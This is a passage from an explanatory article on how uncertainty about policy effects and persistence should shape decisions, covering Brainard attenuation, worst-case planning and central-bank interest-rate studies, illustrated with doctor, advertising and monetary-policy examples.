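Suppose an agent wants to sell 10 more crates in this shop, where each unit of advertising sells 2 more. Data from the other shops give an estimate of 1 crate per unit, with a standard error of 0.1. The relative uncertainty appears to be a tenth, so the agent scales down by only 1 per cent and buys 9.9 units. Sales rise by almost 20 crates, and the agent misses its target by about as much as if it had not advertised.

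Even a tiny possible bias in the estimate restores the minimax case for inaction with one target. Suppose advertising slightly raises sales in one shop, where the estimate is too low by the same amount, and slightly lowers sales in another, where the estimate is too high by the same amount. The estimates from both shops then have the same distribution around zero, so no rule based on them can distinguish the shops. Any budget that helps in one shop hurts in the other. Averaged over the two, the expected loss is the loss from doing nothing plus a term that grows with the square of the budget.

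This result is about guarantees. An agent can correct for noise it has measured, but a bias it doesn't know about affects its action uncorrected. Noise is still harmful, because at any given true effect, a precise estimate usually leads to better decisions than a noisy one. A pooled estimate with a trivial bias will often beat a tiny trial.

If the agent has some idea of how large the bias might be, it can partly allow for it by treating it as a second source of error and adding its variance to the squared standard error. With an estimate of 2, a standard error of 1 and a possible bias of about 1 in either direction, the best action falls from 4 units to 20/(4 + 2), or 3.3. This improves the average result over the biases the agent considers plausible, but does not give a worst-case guarantee.

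Central banks choose between two ways of estimating how the economy responds to a change in interest rates. A *vector autoregression* is a model in which each variable depends on recent values of all the variables, and the economist runs it forward to trace the response. When it includes only a few past values of each variable, its estimates are precise but can be biased if the model misses some of the dynamics. A *local projection* estimates the response at each later date directly, with less bias and more noise. Vector autoregressions tend to have lower mean squared error in simulations, but Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer local projections as the basis for policy.

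### What the rules give for American interest rates

They apply this to the US Federal Reserve, building on an earlier study by Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters. The policymaker changes the interest rate once to try to keep unemployment and inflation close to target over the next five years. Each variable in each quarter counts as a separate target, so there are 40 targets for one instrument. The gaps from target come from the Fed's forecasts on 90 dates between 1980 and 2022.

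The attenuation factor is 0.706, so the cautious rule changes interest rates by about 29 per cent less than the plug-in rule. In the one-action formula, this corresponds to a relative uncertainty of about 0.65, somewhat more than the 0.5 in the doctor example. The cautious rule still gives a clear change in interest rates on most of the dates.

Montiel Olea and colleagues used simulated data, for which the true effects are known, to test whether the smaller changes are better. They estimated a model of the US economy, treated it as the truth, and generated 10,000 artificial histories from it. For each history, they re-estimated the effects, computed both actions on all 90 dates, and calculated the losses under the true model.

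The cautious rule had the smaller loss only 49.8 per cent of the time, and the median difference in loss between it and the plug-in rule was close to zero. Someone who watched a handful of decisions would probably see no benefit from caution. But the plug-in rule's mean loss was higher by 10.2 per cent of the loss from doing nothing, and in the worst 1 per cent of cases its excess loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. On every date, the plug-in rule was also more likely to do harm, often twice as likely.

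The average difference is equivalent to having inflation or unemployment 0.47 percentage points off target for five years. The cautious rule therefore works like insurance. It does slightly worse in many ordinary cases and better in rare bad ones, when the estimated effect happens to be small. The exercise treats each date as a separate decision and ignores the effects of earlier ones, so it does not show how the rules would perform over a run of decisions.

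In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, a second paper from the same month, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) study a central bank that chooses a path of interest rates over eight quarters. The bank wants to close the gap between output and its normal level and hold inflation at 2 per cent. It surprises the public every quarter in one version and announces its path in advance in the other. They compare the plug-in rule with a *Bayes rule*, which minimises the expected loss averaged over all parameter values that remain plausible given the data and some prior beliefs.

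They took 5,000 plausible sets of parameters for the US economy, treated each in turn as true, and simulated up to 400 noisy estimates of each. When the bank acted by surprise, the Bayes rule had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for more than 99.9 per cent of the parameter sets, and the plug-in rule's median regret was 7.92 times that of the Bayes rule. When the bank announced a path, the Bayes rule had the lower expected loss for 95.1 per cent of the sets, and the plug-in rule's median regret was 2.99 times as large.

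These ratios compare only avoidable losses. The ratios of total losses would be smaller, because much of the loss comes from shocks that no policy can prevent. The test probably favours the Bayes rule somewhat, since the parameter sets came from an analysis with prior beliefs similar to the rule's own. On the other hand, Kitagawa and Martinalli discarded simulated estimates that led to extreme interest rates (about 1 per cent of estimates in the surprise version), and the plug-in rule had the larger loss in almost all of the discarded cases.

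In their example from 2006, the Fed's interest rate was 3.98 per cent at the end of 2005. Under the surprise version, the plug-in path reaches 15.2 per cent in the second quarter, falls, and then climbs to 16.2 per cent in the seventh. The plug-in rule gives huge movements at certain horizons because interest rates are estimated to have little effect there. The Bayes path is smoother and more moderate, though still well above the rates the Fed chose.

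When the bank announces a path instead, the plug-in rule switches from very high rates to rates below 3 per cent from the fourth quarter on. The Bayes rule gives tighter policy than the Fed's in both versions. With several instruments, then, allowing for uncertainty shrinks the plug-in action and can also change the mix of actions, and sometimes the direction, because the decision-maker relies less on the effects that are hardest to measure.

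### Older estimates of the cut

Economists have been putting numbers on attenuation since the late 1990s, and their answers range from almost nothing to a half.

*Rethinking the Role of NAIRU in Monetary Policy* (Estrella and Mishkin, 1999) finds a reduction at the low end of the range. It uses a simple model of how interest rates affect unemployment and how unemployment affects inflation in the United States. The NAIRU is the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady. Allowing for uncertainty lowers the two responses in the best interest-rate rule from 1.70 to 1.59 and from 2.56 to 2.49, or by about 6 and 3 per cent. Bank of England researchers report these numbers in *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (Hall, Salmon and colleagues, 1999).

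The economist Brian Sack used a vector autoregression for the same country and found a far larger effect. According to Hall and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty roughly halved the first response to an inflation shock. Ben Martin and Chris Salmon applied Sack's method to Britain and found qualitatively similar results.

The next table converts these cuts into the relative uncertainty that would produce them in the one-action formula. None of the models is that simple, so the conversion only puts the cuts on a common scale.

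| Study | Cut in the response | Equivalent relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Estrella and Mishkin | 3 and 6 per cent | 0.17 and 0.26 |
| Montiel Olea and colleagues | 29 per cent | 0.65 |
| Sack | about 50 per cent | about 1 |

Other studies report the direction of the effect but no comparable number. Hall and colleagues used a five-equation model of the British economy in which the central bank controls the money supply and responds to forecasts of national spending. More additive uncertainty did not change the best strength of response, while more multiplicative uncertainty lowered it. This matches Brainard's theory, although the theory does not guarantee it for the simple kind of rule they used. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* reports that Glenn Rudebusch found that uncertainty about the average effect of interest rates on output had some influence on how strongly to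 respond, while uncertainty about the average effect of output on inflation had little. Sala, Söderström and Trigari used a more detailed model in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in an Estimated Model with Labour Market Frictions* and found that uncertainty about the parameters had a limited effect on the design of policy.

The cuts vary so widely partly because they depend on the square of the relative uncertainty. The equivalent relative uncertainty in the table rises about sixfold from the smallest figure to the largest, while the cut rises almost twentyfold. Two economists who differ moderately on the precision of an estimate can therefore reach very different conclusions about how much to hold back.

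The models also differ in how uncertain their coefficients are. Estrella and Mishkin's model has few coefficients, estimated from four decades of data, so its standard errors are small. A vector autoregression has many more coefficients, each with its own error, and those errors accumulate as the model forecasts further ahead. Precision can also vary widely within one equation. In the British model, two coefficients link growth in the money supply to growth in output, with t-statistics of 0.36 and 1.68. Based on the first coefficient alone, the scaled-down action would be 11 per cent of the plug-in action. Based on the second alone, it would be 74 per cent.

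The studies also do not all measure the same thing. Sack's figure is for the first move after a shock. A central bank that halves its first move can make up the difference later, so some of this cut may be gradualism rather than attenuation. Sack was also trying to explain why the Fed changes interest rates so smoothly, a question about timing. The 29 per cent in the newer study applies to a one-off action, so it is the closest of the three to Brainard's problem.

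Central banks may know the effects of their actions less well than the small cuts imply. A simple model has small standard errors partly because the economist has assumed away other possibilities, and the standard errors are valid only if those assumptions are right. Such assumptions have often been wrong. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) follows estimates of two central numbers in monetary economics, including the response of inflation to slack in the economy. Each generation of economists relaxed an assumption made by the previous one and thereby found a bias in the earlier estimates.

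A cut of 3 per cent from a tightly specified model is therefore better read as an adjustment for noise alone. A decision-maker who also doubts the model should usually scale down by more. How much more depends on how wrong the model could be, which the standard error does not measure.

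## Repeated actions, delays and uncertain persistence

The doctor will see the patient again next month, and the advertising agent can change its budget every week. Any deviation from the target that remains after one action may still be there when the next one is due. *Persistence* is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step if nobody acts. If persistence is 1, high blood pressure stays where it is. If it is 0.5, half of the excess fades by itself each month. If it is above 1, the deviation grows, as an unpaid debt does when it accrues interest.

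Write d for the current deviation and p for persistence. The gap that the next action has to close is pd. After an action a with effect strength b,

next deviation = pd − ba + disturbance

Suppose the effect strength takes a new random value at every step, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent then cannot learn anything about the next value from past results, whereas it could if the strength were fixed.

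The agent wants a low total of squared deviations over all future steps. Acting may also have a cost of its own, such as money or side effects, so each step adds r times a² to the loss, where r is the *action cost weight*. The best action is proportional to the deviation:

a = pμVd / (r + V(μ² + σ²))

Here p stands for the average persistence, and V is the total expected loss, from one step onwards, per unit of squared deviation at that step. If persistence is itself random, with variance τ², then V solves

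V = 1 + V(p² + τ²) − V²p²μ² / (r + V(μ² + σ²))

The 1 is the loss at the current step. The middle term is the future loss if the agent does nothing now, and the last term is how much the best action reduces the loss. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell and Summers, 2020) gives the same pair of formulas for systems with many variables.

The variance of the effect strength appears in the denominator of the action, as it did for a single action. If there is no penalty for acting (r = 0), V cancels and the action is μpd/(μ² + σ²), which is Brainard's formula applied to the gap pd. A doctor facing a gap of 10 still prescribes 4 milligrams, however many appointments remain.

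Engineers solved this problem, which they call control with multiplicative noise, before economists took it up. *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (Barratt and Boyd, 2018) credits Drenick and Shaw with a solution published in 1964, three years before Brainard's paper. This kind of control is also used in finance, where an investor's wealth carries over from period to period and the returns on new investments are random. *Explicit Solution for Constrained Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control with Multiplicative Noise* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2017) shows that the solution stays simple even when the action has limits, such as a ban on negative holdings.

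Gravell and Summers tested how much the extra term in the denominator helps when a controller has to estimate the system from noisy data. They ran 100,000 simulations of a system whose persistence and effect strength were both 1, and compared two controllers that used the same data. The first treated its estimates as exact. The second measured the variance of its estimates by generating artificial histories from the estimated model and re-estimating the model on each, then put that variance into the formula. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the second controller's loss was many orders of magnitude lower for roughly the first 40 steps, after which the difference faded because the estimates had improved. Gravell and Summers add that the benefit was less clear in some larger systems, especially early on, when the estimates were very poor.

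### How a smaller action becomes a series of actions

With the running numbers and a persistence of 1, each dose lowers blood pressure permanently. The doctor's first dose of 4 milligrams lowers it by 8 points on average, which leaves 2 points to go. At the next appointment, the same rule gives a further 0.8 milligrams, which leaves 0.4 points on average. The agent closes 80 per cent of the remaining gap at each step. Economists call this pattern partial adjustment, and *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives it as the best response in the simplest repeated version of Brainard's problem.

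Attenuation at each step therefore produces gradualism over the whole sequence. Whether the agent also does less in total depends on what happens to the part it leaves for later. The table gives averages for a starting deviation of 10.

| Persistence | Plug-in action | First attenuated action | Total of attenuated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 8.6 |

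As in Martin's model of a central bank, an agent that starts more cautiously does less in total than one that takes the plug-in action at once if deviations fade, and the same amount if they last. If deviations grow, the postponed part of the correction is larger by the time the agent makes it, so the more cautious agent can end up doing more in total.

Martin gives three conditions for gradualism. Deviations have to persist, because otherwise nothing is left to correct at the next step. Acting has to have a drawback, which here is the variance that each action adds. And the loss has to grow more than proportionally with the size of the miss, so that several small actions are better than one large one.

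Side effects can also justify smaller doses, even when the doctor knows the effect strength exactly. If they carry an action cost weight of 1, the best first dose is 4.14 milligrams instead of 5, and the rest again follows in smaller doses. A series of small steps is therefore weak evidence that a decision-maker is allowing for an uncertain effect. The same ambiguity applies to central banks, which usually change interest rates more gently than economists' models recommend. Söderström (1999) found that a less restricted model that also allowed for uncertain parameters gave interest-rate paths very close to those the Federal Reserve chose. That fits Brainard's explanation, though part of the improvement came from the change of model.

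### When the uncertain quantity is persistence

So far the agent has known how long a deviation lasts. Now suppose it knows exactly what its action does, but not how much of the remaining deviation will persist.

Take a deviation of 12 that will still be 12 at the next step if the agent does nothing. Each unit of action removes 1 unit of deviation, and the action cost weight is 1. Whatever the agent leaves, 12 − a, counts once at that step. It then carries over to one final step, at which the agent cannot act. Persistence into the final step has a mean of 1 and a variance of v, so the expected loss is

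a² + (12 − a)² + (1 + v)(12 − a)²

If persistence is certain (v = 0), the best action is 8, which leaves a gap of 4. The agent does not close the whole gap because closing the last few units would do more harm than good.

Now let persistence be either 0 or 2 with equal chance, so v = 1 and the remaining 4 becomes either 0 or 8. Its average size is still 4, but its average square doubles from 16 to 32. Leaving a deviation in place therefore adds more to the expected loss, and the best action rises from 8 to 9. An action of 9 gives an expected loss of 108, compared with 112 for an action of 8.

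An uncertain effect strength multiplies the action, so doing less reduces the variance it causes. Uncertain persistence multiplies whatever deviation remains after the action, so doing more reduces the variance from that source.

The result still holds if the agent can act again, at the same cost, before the final step. Its best first action is then 7.2 when persistence is certain and 8.6 when the variance is 1. But the result requires an action cost. Without one, the agent would remove all 12 units whether or not persistence is certain, leaving no deviation for persistence to multiply. For the same reason, the rule in Martin's model, which has no action cost, does not depend on the variance of persistence.

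The running example can include both kinds of uncertainty. The next table gives the best first dose when the doctor can act indefinitely, the deviation is 10, the average persistence is 1 and the action cost weight is 1.

| | Persistence certain | Persistence with variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect strength certain | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Effect strength with standard deviation 1 | 3.51 | 3.80 |

When effect strength and persistence are both uncertain, the best dose is still below the 4.14 milligrams that would be best under certainty. In this simple model, uncertain persistence can cancel the reduction caused by the penalty on acting, but it can never push the dose above what would be best without that penalty. Without it, the best dose is 5 milligrams when the effect strength is certain and 4 when it is not.

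### From Shupp to Söderström

Economists usually trace the reversal to a 1979 paper by Craine, but Shupp had derived it in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (1976). Shupp studied a government that uses spending to keep national income on target and dislikes large changes in spending. Earlier writers had followed Brainard in attributing any stronger response to covariance, but Shupp showed that uncertain persistence can also cause one, even without covariance.

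Shupp also simulated a larger model, with two policy instruments and twelve periods. The first-period response of one instrument was 31.8 under certainty. It rose to as much as 35.1 when only persistence was uncertain, and fell to 26.9 when only the effects of policy were uncertain. With every source of uncertainty included, it was 29.5, so Brainard's effect modestly outweighed the opposing effect of uncertain persistence. This result depended on the variances Shupp chose, and he advised simulating any specific model before drawing even a qualitative conclusion.

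Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, brought the result to the kind of model that central banks use to think about inflation. The model has two equations, with inflation, output and the interest rate all measured from their long-run levels:

next inflation = α × inflation + β × output + shock

next output = δ × output − γ × (interest rate − inflation) + shock

In the model, a higher interest rate lowers output one period later, and lower output reduces inflation one period after that. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, re-solves the model with Söderström's values, which come from estimates for the euro area: β is 0.34, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.77. The persistence of inflation, α, has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. With these values, an extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers inflation by only about 0.14 points two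 periods later.

If the central bank cares about output as well as inflation, uncertainty about α makes it respond more strongly to both. With these values and equal weights on the two, it raises the interest rate by 3.5 percentage points for each point of excess inflation, up from 3.1 under certainty. Its response to output rises from 2.6 to 2.8. Söderström found that uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the response.

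The reason is the same as in the two-step example. The bank can reduce inflation only by pushing output away from its normal level, and this is its action cost. If the bank puts no weight on output, the action is free, and the best responses are 8.35 to inflation and 4.42 to output whether or not persistence is uncertain. (Such a bank still responds to output because output now helps to predict inflation later.)

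That last result puzzled Pinkwart because Craine's model also had a single target and nothing that acted as an action cost, yet uncertain persistence led to a tighter policy there, with lower average growth of the money supply. Pinkwart traces the difference to what the random persistence multiplies. In Söderström's version it multiplies the deviation of inflation from target, so it adds no variance when inflation is on target. If it multiplies the whole inflation rate instead, inflation of 2 per cent is less predictable than inflation of 1 per cent, so the bank has a reason to aim a little below its target.

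With a 2 per cent inflation target and no weight on output, the interest rate the bank sets when everything is on target rises by 2.9 percentage points, but its response to each further point of inflation does not change. The same uncertainty can therefore strengthen an agent's response to deviations or shift its overall level of activity, depending on a modelling choice that is easy to overlook.

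Later work has supported the same direction, but with conditions. Moessner (2005), in *Optimal discretionary policy and uncertainty about inflation persistence*, used a model of the euro area in which people partly look ahead, and found that a stronger response may be best, depending on the central bank's objectives. After the inflation surge of the early 2020s, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, argued that uncertainty about wages, profits and prices called for the European Central Bank to raise interest rates earlier, as insurance against inflation lasting longer than expected. They sought a path that protects against bad cases rather than one that minimises the average loss.

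### Persistence that is fixed but unknown

Persistence may also be fixed but unknown to the agent. A stronger response can then be best even if there is no penalty for acting, provided the agent must commit to its action in advance.

Suppose a deviation of 10 is equally likely to last or to vanish by the next step. The average persistence is one half, so the plug-in action removes 5 units. If the deviation lasts, the agent is 5 short at each of the next two steps. If it vanishes, the agent overshoots by 5 at the next step, but the overshoot then vanishes too. Because a shortfall occurs only when deviations last, it does more damage than an overshoot of the same size, and the best action over these two steps removes 6.7 units.

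*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* models the Australian economy with five estimated equations and a central bank that sets its path of interest rates in advance and never revises its estimates. Allowing for uncertainty made the best response stronger after most types of shock. The paper explains this with a one-equation version of the model, in which uncertainty only about the effect of policy weakened the response and uncertainty only about persistence strengthened it.

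The assumption that the bank never learns matters a lot here. In the example, one step is enough to find out whether the deviation lasts, and an agent that could then correct its action without penalty would go back to removing 5 units. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that new data may sharpen the estimates, but the economy keeps changing.

Delay adds another reason for a stronger response. Suppose that persistence is fixed at either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and that an action takes effect only after two steps. By then a deviation of 10 will have become either 2.5 or 22.5, which averages 12.5. An agent that used the average persistence of 1 would plan for 10, underestimating the expected deviation even before applying Brainard's formula.

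Covariance can strengthen the response here too, as it did for the shop whose advertising sold most in slow months. In Martin's version, persistence and effect strength covary, so actions work best when deviations last longest. In the running example with free actions, this covariance would have to exceed 0.5 to raise the dose above the plug-in 5 milligrams. Martin calls relying on it "an optimistic way of controlling the economy".

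### When caution cannot keep a deviation under control

When deviations grow by themselves, no rule of this kind works once uncertainty passes a certain threshold. The expected loss over an unlimited future is then infinite whatever the agent does, so the problem of minimising it has no solution. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) showed this for a simple single-variable example in *The uncertainty threshold principle*.

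The threshold follows from the one-action formula. The best action multiplies the average squared deviation by p²σ²/(μ² + σ²). This average shrinks over time only if the factor is below 1; otherwise, the total over all steps grows without limit. Adding a penalty on action does not change the threshold. Uncertain persistence makes deviations harder to control because its variance adds directly to the factor.

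When the persistence p is 1 or less, there is no limit on the relative uncertainty of the effect, σ/μ, because σ²/(μ² + σ²) is always below 1. When p is above 1, the limit is 1/√(p² − 1).

| Growth factor per step | Limit on relative uncertainty | Attenuation factor at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.12 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 2.18 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

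An agent can control a slowly growing problem even when its uncertainty is very large. The limit is much lower for a problem that doubles at every step, and the doctor's relative uncertainty of 0.5 is close to it. The last column shows that at this limit the formula still recommends three quarters of the plug-in action, so the agent could not tell from the size of the recommended action that control was about to fail.

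The agent may not see the danger in its results either. Suppose that the deviation doubles at each step, that the relative uncertainty is 0.6, just over the limit, and that the effect strength is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6. Under the best rule, a weak effect makes the deviation 41 per cent larger, and a strong one shrinks it to about a third of its size on the other side of the target. In a typical long run, strong effects are frequent enough that the deviation shrinks. But ten weak effects in a row, which have a chance of about one in a thousand, multiply it by more than 30. These rare streaks make the average squared deviation grow by about 6 per cent at every step.

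Changing the degree of caution does not stop the deviation from growing. The average squared deviation grows by 36 per cent per step with half the plug-in action and by 44 per cent with the full plug-in action. It quadruples at each step if the agent does nothing. The cautious action is still the best one available at each step, but it only slows the growth.

In practice the loss is always finite, because tasks end and budgets and doses have upper limits. Squared loss also weights the rare streaks heavily, and an agent that cared only about the typical run would see no failure. Whether it should care about the rare streaks depends on the consequences of a large deviation. A business with thirty times its usual unsold stock would have a bad month, but a boiler would explode at thirty times its usual pressure.

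Gravell and Summers reached the threshold when their estimates were poor. The formula then has no solution, so their algorithm scales down the variances until one exists. This is reasonable in their setting, where the true effect strength is fixed and only the estimate is uncertain. If the effect does change from step to step, understating its variance lets the agent compute an action but doesn't stop the growth.

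An agent whose relative uncertainty is above the limit has to change the problem instead. With a growth factor of 2 and a relative uncertainty of 0.6, reducing the growth factor to 1.9 would be enough to bring the deviation under control. Sharing the action between two equally good instruments with independent errors would also be enough, because it lowers the relative uncertainty to 0.42. Acting twice as often works too if the effect varies independently each time, because the deviation then grows by a factor of only 1.41 between actions, which raises the limit to 1.

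## Worst-case planning and unequal costs of error

Every rule so far needs a mean and a standard deviation for the effect strength, but a doctor with a new drug may have neither. Suppose the doctor is sure that each milligram lowers blood pressure by between 1 and 3 points, but has no idea which values in that range are more likely. Without probabilities, the doctor cannot calculate an expected loss.

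The doctor can still use minimax, which means picking the dose whose worst loss over the range is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended this in 1950 for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) reviews the debate that followed when economists took up the idea, and uses minimax to solve Brainard's problem.

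### A range of effects but no probabilities

With a gap of 10, the worst loss always comes at one end of the range.

| Dose (mg) | Loss if the effect is 1 | Loss if the effect is 3 | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 1 | 49 |
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 16 | 64 | 64 |

At 5 milligrams, the loss is the same for the most resistant patient and the most sensitive one. A smaller dose is worse for the resistant patient and a larger dose is worse for the sensitive one, so the minimax dose is 5 milligrams. As long as every effect strength in the range is positive, the minimax action is the gap divided by the midpoint of the range. Here that equals the plug-in action, so minimax planning does not attenuate the dose.

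A doctor who gave every value between 1 and 3 equal weight would prescribe slightly less. With a mean of 2 and a variance of one third, Brainard's formula gives 4.62 milligrams. That dose has a lower average loss than 5 milligrams (7.7 against 8.3) but a higher worst-case loss (29 against 25).

Attenuation comes from weighing the harm of a smaller action against its benefit, which minimax does not do. Going from 5 milligrams to 4 raises the resistant patient's loss by 11 and lowers the sensitive patient's loss by 21. Brainard's formula includes both changes, but minimax includes only the increase of 11.

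The economist Christopher Sims rejected minimax as a rule for policy, but he thought policymakers could work out which beliefs would justify the minimax action and then ask whether those beliefs are reasonable. If the only possible responses are 1 and 3, a doctor who minimises expected loss would choose the minimax dose of 5 milligrams only if she believed that three patients in four were resistant. With those odds, the average effect is 1.5, so the plug-in dose is 6.67 milligrams, and an attenuation factor of 0.75 reduces it to 5.

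The answer also depends on where the best estimate lies within the range. If the best estimate is 2 but the range runs from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3 and the minimax dose is 3.33 milligrams. If the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5 and the minimax dose is 6.67 milligrams. Barlevy concludes that worst-case planning leads to caution when an action could turn out far stronger than expected but not far weaker, and to a stronger response in the opposite case. When past data are equally informative about errors in both directions, the range will be roughly symmetric around the best estimate, and the response will be about the same as under certainty.

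### When the action might backfire

An agent that cuts a shop's prices to raise revenue has a harder problem, because the cut may lower revenue instead. Suppose the effect strength could be anything from −1 to 5. The midpoint is still 2, but an action of 5 now leaves the outcome 15 away from the target at either end of the range, for a loss of 225. Doing nothing has a loss of 100. Any price cut has a larger loss than that if the effect is −1, and any price rise does if the effect is 5. The minimax action is therefore zero, as it is for any range that includes both negative and positive values.

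This is a very pessimistic choice. An agent that gave every value in the range equal weight would take an action of 2.86 and expect a loss of 43. If only the two extremes were possible, an agent minimising expected loss would do nothing only if it put the chance of backfiring at five in six.

The change from acting to not acting is also abrupt. The minimax action is 5 when the effect ranges from 0.01 to 3.99, but zero when it ranges from −0.01 to 4.01. Nobody could tell these ranges apart in practice. In the second range, doing nothing instead of choosing 5 lowers the worst loss only from 101 to 100, but if the effect is really 2, it raises the loss from 0 to 100. Barlevy sees "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in this. If every effect in the range were weighted equally, the action would fall only from 3.76 to 3.74.

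The statistician Leonard Savage thought minimax too pessimistic and proposed minimising the largest regret instead. That does not help here because regret almost always equals loss. Someone who knew the effect strength could close the gap exactly unless the effect was zero.

### An imaginary opponent

These examples took the range as given, but a central bank has to construct its own. Barlevy contrasts this with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile into a forest from a straight road, falls asleep, and wakes up not knowing which way the road is. The road must touch a circle with a one-mile radius around the hiker, so the puzzle itself determines where the road could be. Walking one mile out and then around the circle guarantees reaching the road within 7.28 miles, and a better path cuts this to about 6.40. Nothing comparable determines which models of the economy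 a central bank should guard against.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent dealt with this using *robust control*, a set of methods from engineering. The policymaker starts with a benchmark model and imagines an opponent who distorts it to do as much damage as possible. The opponent either has to stay within a set distance of the benchmark or incurs a penalty that grows with the distance. Distance here means how much the distorted model's predictions differ from the benchmark's. One way to set the limit is to exclude any model that clearly conflicts with the historical data.

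Planning for the worst case often leads to stronger responses. Suppose the gap is 10, the effect strength is known to be 2 and the action cost weight is 1, so the best action is 4. Now suppose that after the agent acts, an opponent can widen the remaining gap by w points but incurs a penalty of 2w². If the agent leaves a gap of m points, the opponent does best by adding another m. The agent's loss from the gap, after subtracting the opponent's penalty, is then 2m² instead of m², so the best action rises to 4.44.

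Uncertain persistence strengthened the response for a similar reason, and both results require a penalty on acting. Without that penalty, the agent would close the whole gap and the opponent would have no gap to double. The opponent in this example works through an outside disturbance, which would not change the action of an agent that minimised expected squared loss.

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2000) applied robust control to a two-equation model of the US economy, treating the model as an approximation of unknown quality. In most cases, the robust policies were more aggressive than the best policies without this uncertainty. Sargent and Marc Giannoni also found stronger responses, and some economists inferred that worst-case planning makes policy more aggressive in general. Barlevy disputes this generalization and uses simplified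 versions of Sargent's and Giannoni's models to explain their results.

In a version of Sargent's model, the policymaker does not know how persistent shocks are and must choose in advance what fraction of each period's shock to offset in the next. If persistence could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, offsetting half would match the midpoint. But shocks build up when persistence is high, so choosing the wrong fraction then does more damage. The fraction that minimises the worst-case loss (the minimax choice) is therefore higher, at 0.66. A policymaker who considered 0.1 and 0.9 equally likely and minimised the average loss would offset even more, 0.77. The build-up of shocks therefore leads to an aggressive response even without worst-case planning.

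Giannoni's central bank tries to stabilise both inflation and output. Suppose a shock raises inflation by 10 points, and the best estimate is that each point of lost output lowers inflation by 1 point. With equal weights on the two targets, the bank should let inflation rise by 5 and output fall by 5. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the minimax bank plans for 0.5, where lowering inflation requires the largest loss of output, and lets inflation rise by 8. It stabilises output more aggressively and inflation less, so it looks cautious if judged by inflation alone.

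The economist Lars Svensson objects that highly unlikely models can determine a robust policy. Barlevy replies that minimax is meant for people who cannot assign probabilities and so have no basis for calling the worst case unlikely. He regards the choice between minimax and expected loss as a matter of taste. His reply is fair for a decision nobody has faced before, but less convincing for an agent that makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times, because the agent can count how often its actions backfire and use those frequencies as probabilities.

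### When one kind of miss costs more

Squared loss treats shortfalls and overshoots alike, but a doctor may fear one more than the other. Suppose again that the patient is equally likely to respond at a rate of 1 or 3 points per milligram. If shortfalls count four times as heavily as overshoots, the doctor should minimise

4(10 − a)² + (3a − 10)²

The best dose rises from 4 to 5.38 milligrams, which is more than the plug-in dose. If overshoots count four times as heavily instead, it falls to 3.51 milligrams.

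| Weighting | Best dose (mg) |
|---|---|
| Overshoots count four times as much | 3.51 |
| Both count equally | 4 |
| Shortfalls count twice as much | 4.55 |
| Shortfalls count three times as much | 5 |
| Shortfalls count four times as much | 5.38 |

The doctor should return to the plug-in dose only once shortfalls count three times as much as overshoots, because a change in dose has three times as much effect on the sensitive patient as on the resistant one.

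The threshold is lower when the doctor knows the effect better. If the two possible responses lie one standard deviation above and below the mean, the threshold equals (μ + σ)/(μ − σ). This is 3 when the relative uncertainty, σ/μ, is one half, 1.67 when it is one quarter and 1.22 when it is one tenth. A mild dislike of shortfalls can therefore outweigh attenuation when the effect is well known, although both adjustments are then small.

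Additive uncertainty also matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose each milligram lowers blood pressure by exactly 2 points, but outside events will move the reading up or down by 4 points with equal probability. Under squared loss, the doctor can ignore those events and prescribe 5 milligrams. If shortfalls count four times as much as overshoots, the best dose is 6.2 milligrams, which aims 2.4 points past the target.

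### Interest rates near zero

Central banks face unequal risks when interest rates are close to zero. They cannot cut rates much further, because people would rather hold cash than pay to keep money in a bank. Near this *lower bound*, a central bank can still restrain an economy that grows too fast, but has little room to help one that weakens.

Suppose a central bank can add any amount of stimulus today but will be at the bound tomorrow, when it can only take stimulus away. Output is equally likely to rise or fall by 6 tomorrow, and any overshoot today carries over. If the bank aims exactly at its target today, output has an even chance of ending up 6 too low tomorrow, for an expected loss of 18. If it aims 2 above the target, it loses 4 today and has an even chance of losing 16 tomorrow, for a total expected loss of 12. The bank should therefore overshoot on purpose, even though it knows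 exactly how strongly its actions work.

Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, likewise conclude that the lower bound on interest rates calls for looser policy than the average forecast implies. In the model Williams used in 2013 to defend moderation, the bound gives no reason to act early, because the model treats each decision separately. He notes that the bound does give a reason to act early in models where it may constrain policy later.

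This argument matters less when rates are well above zero. The Federal Reserve left its benchmark range at 3.75 to 4 per cent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026).

### Schnabel's case for determination

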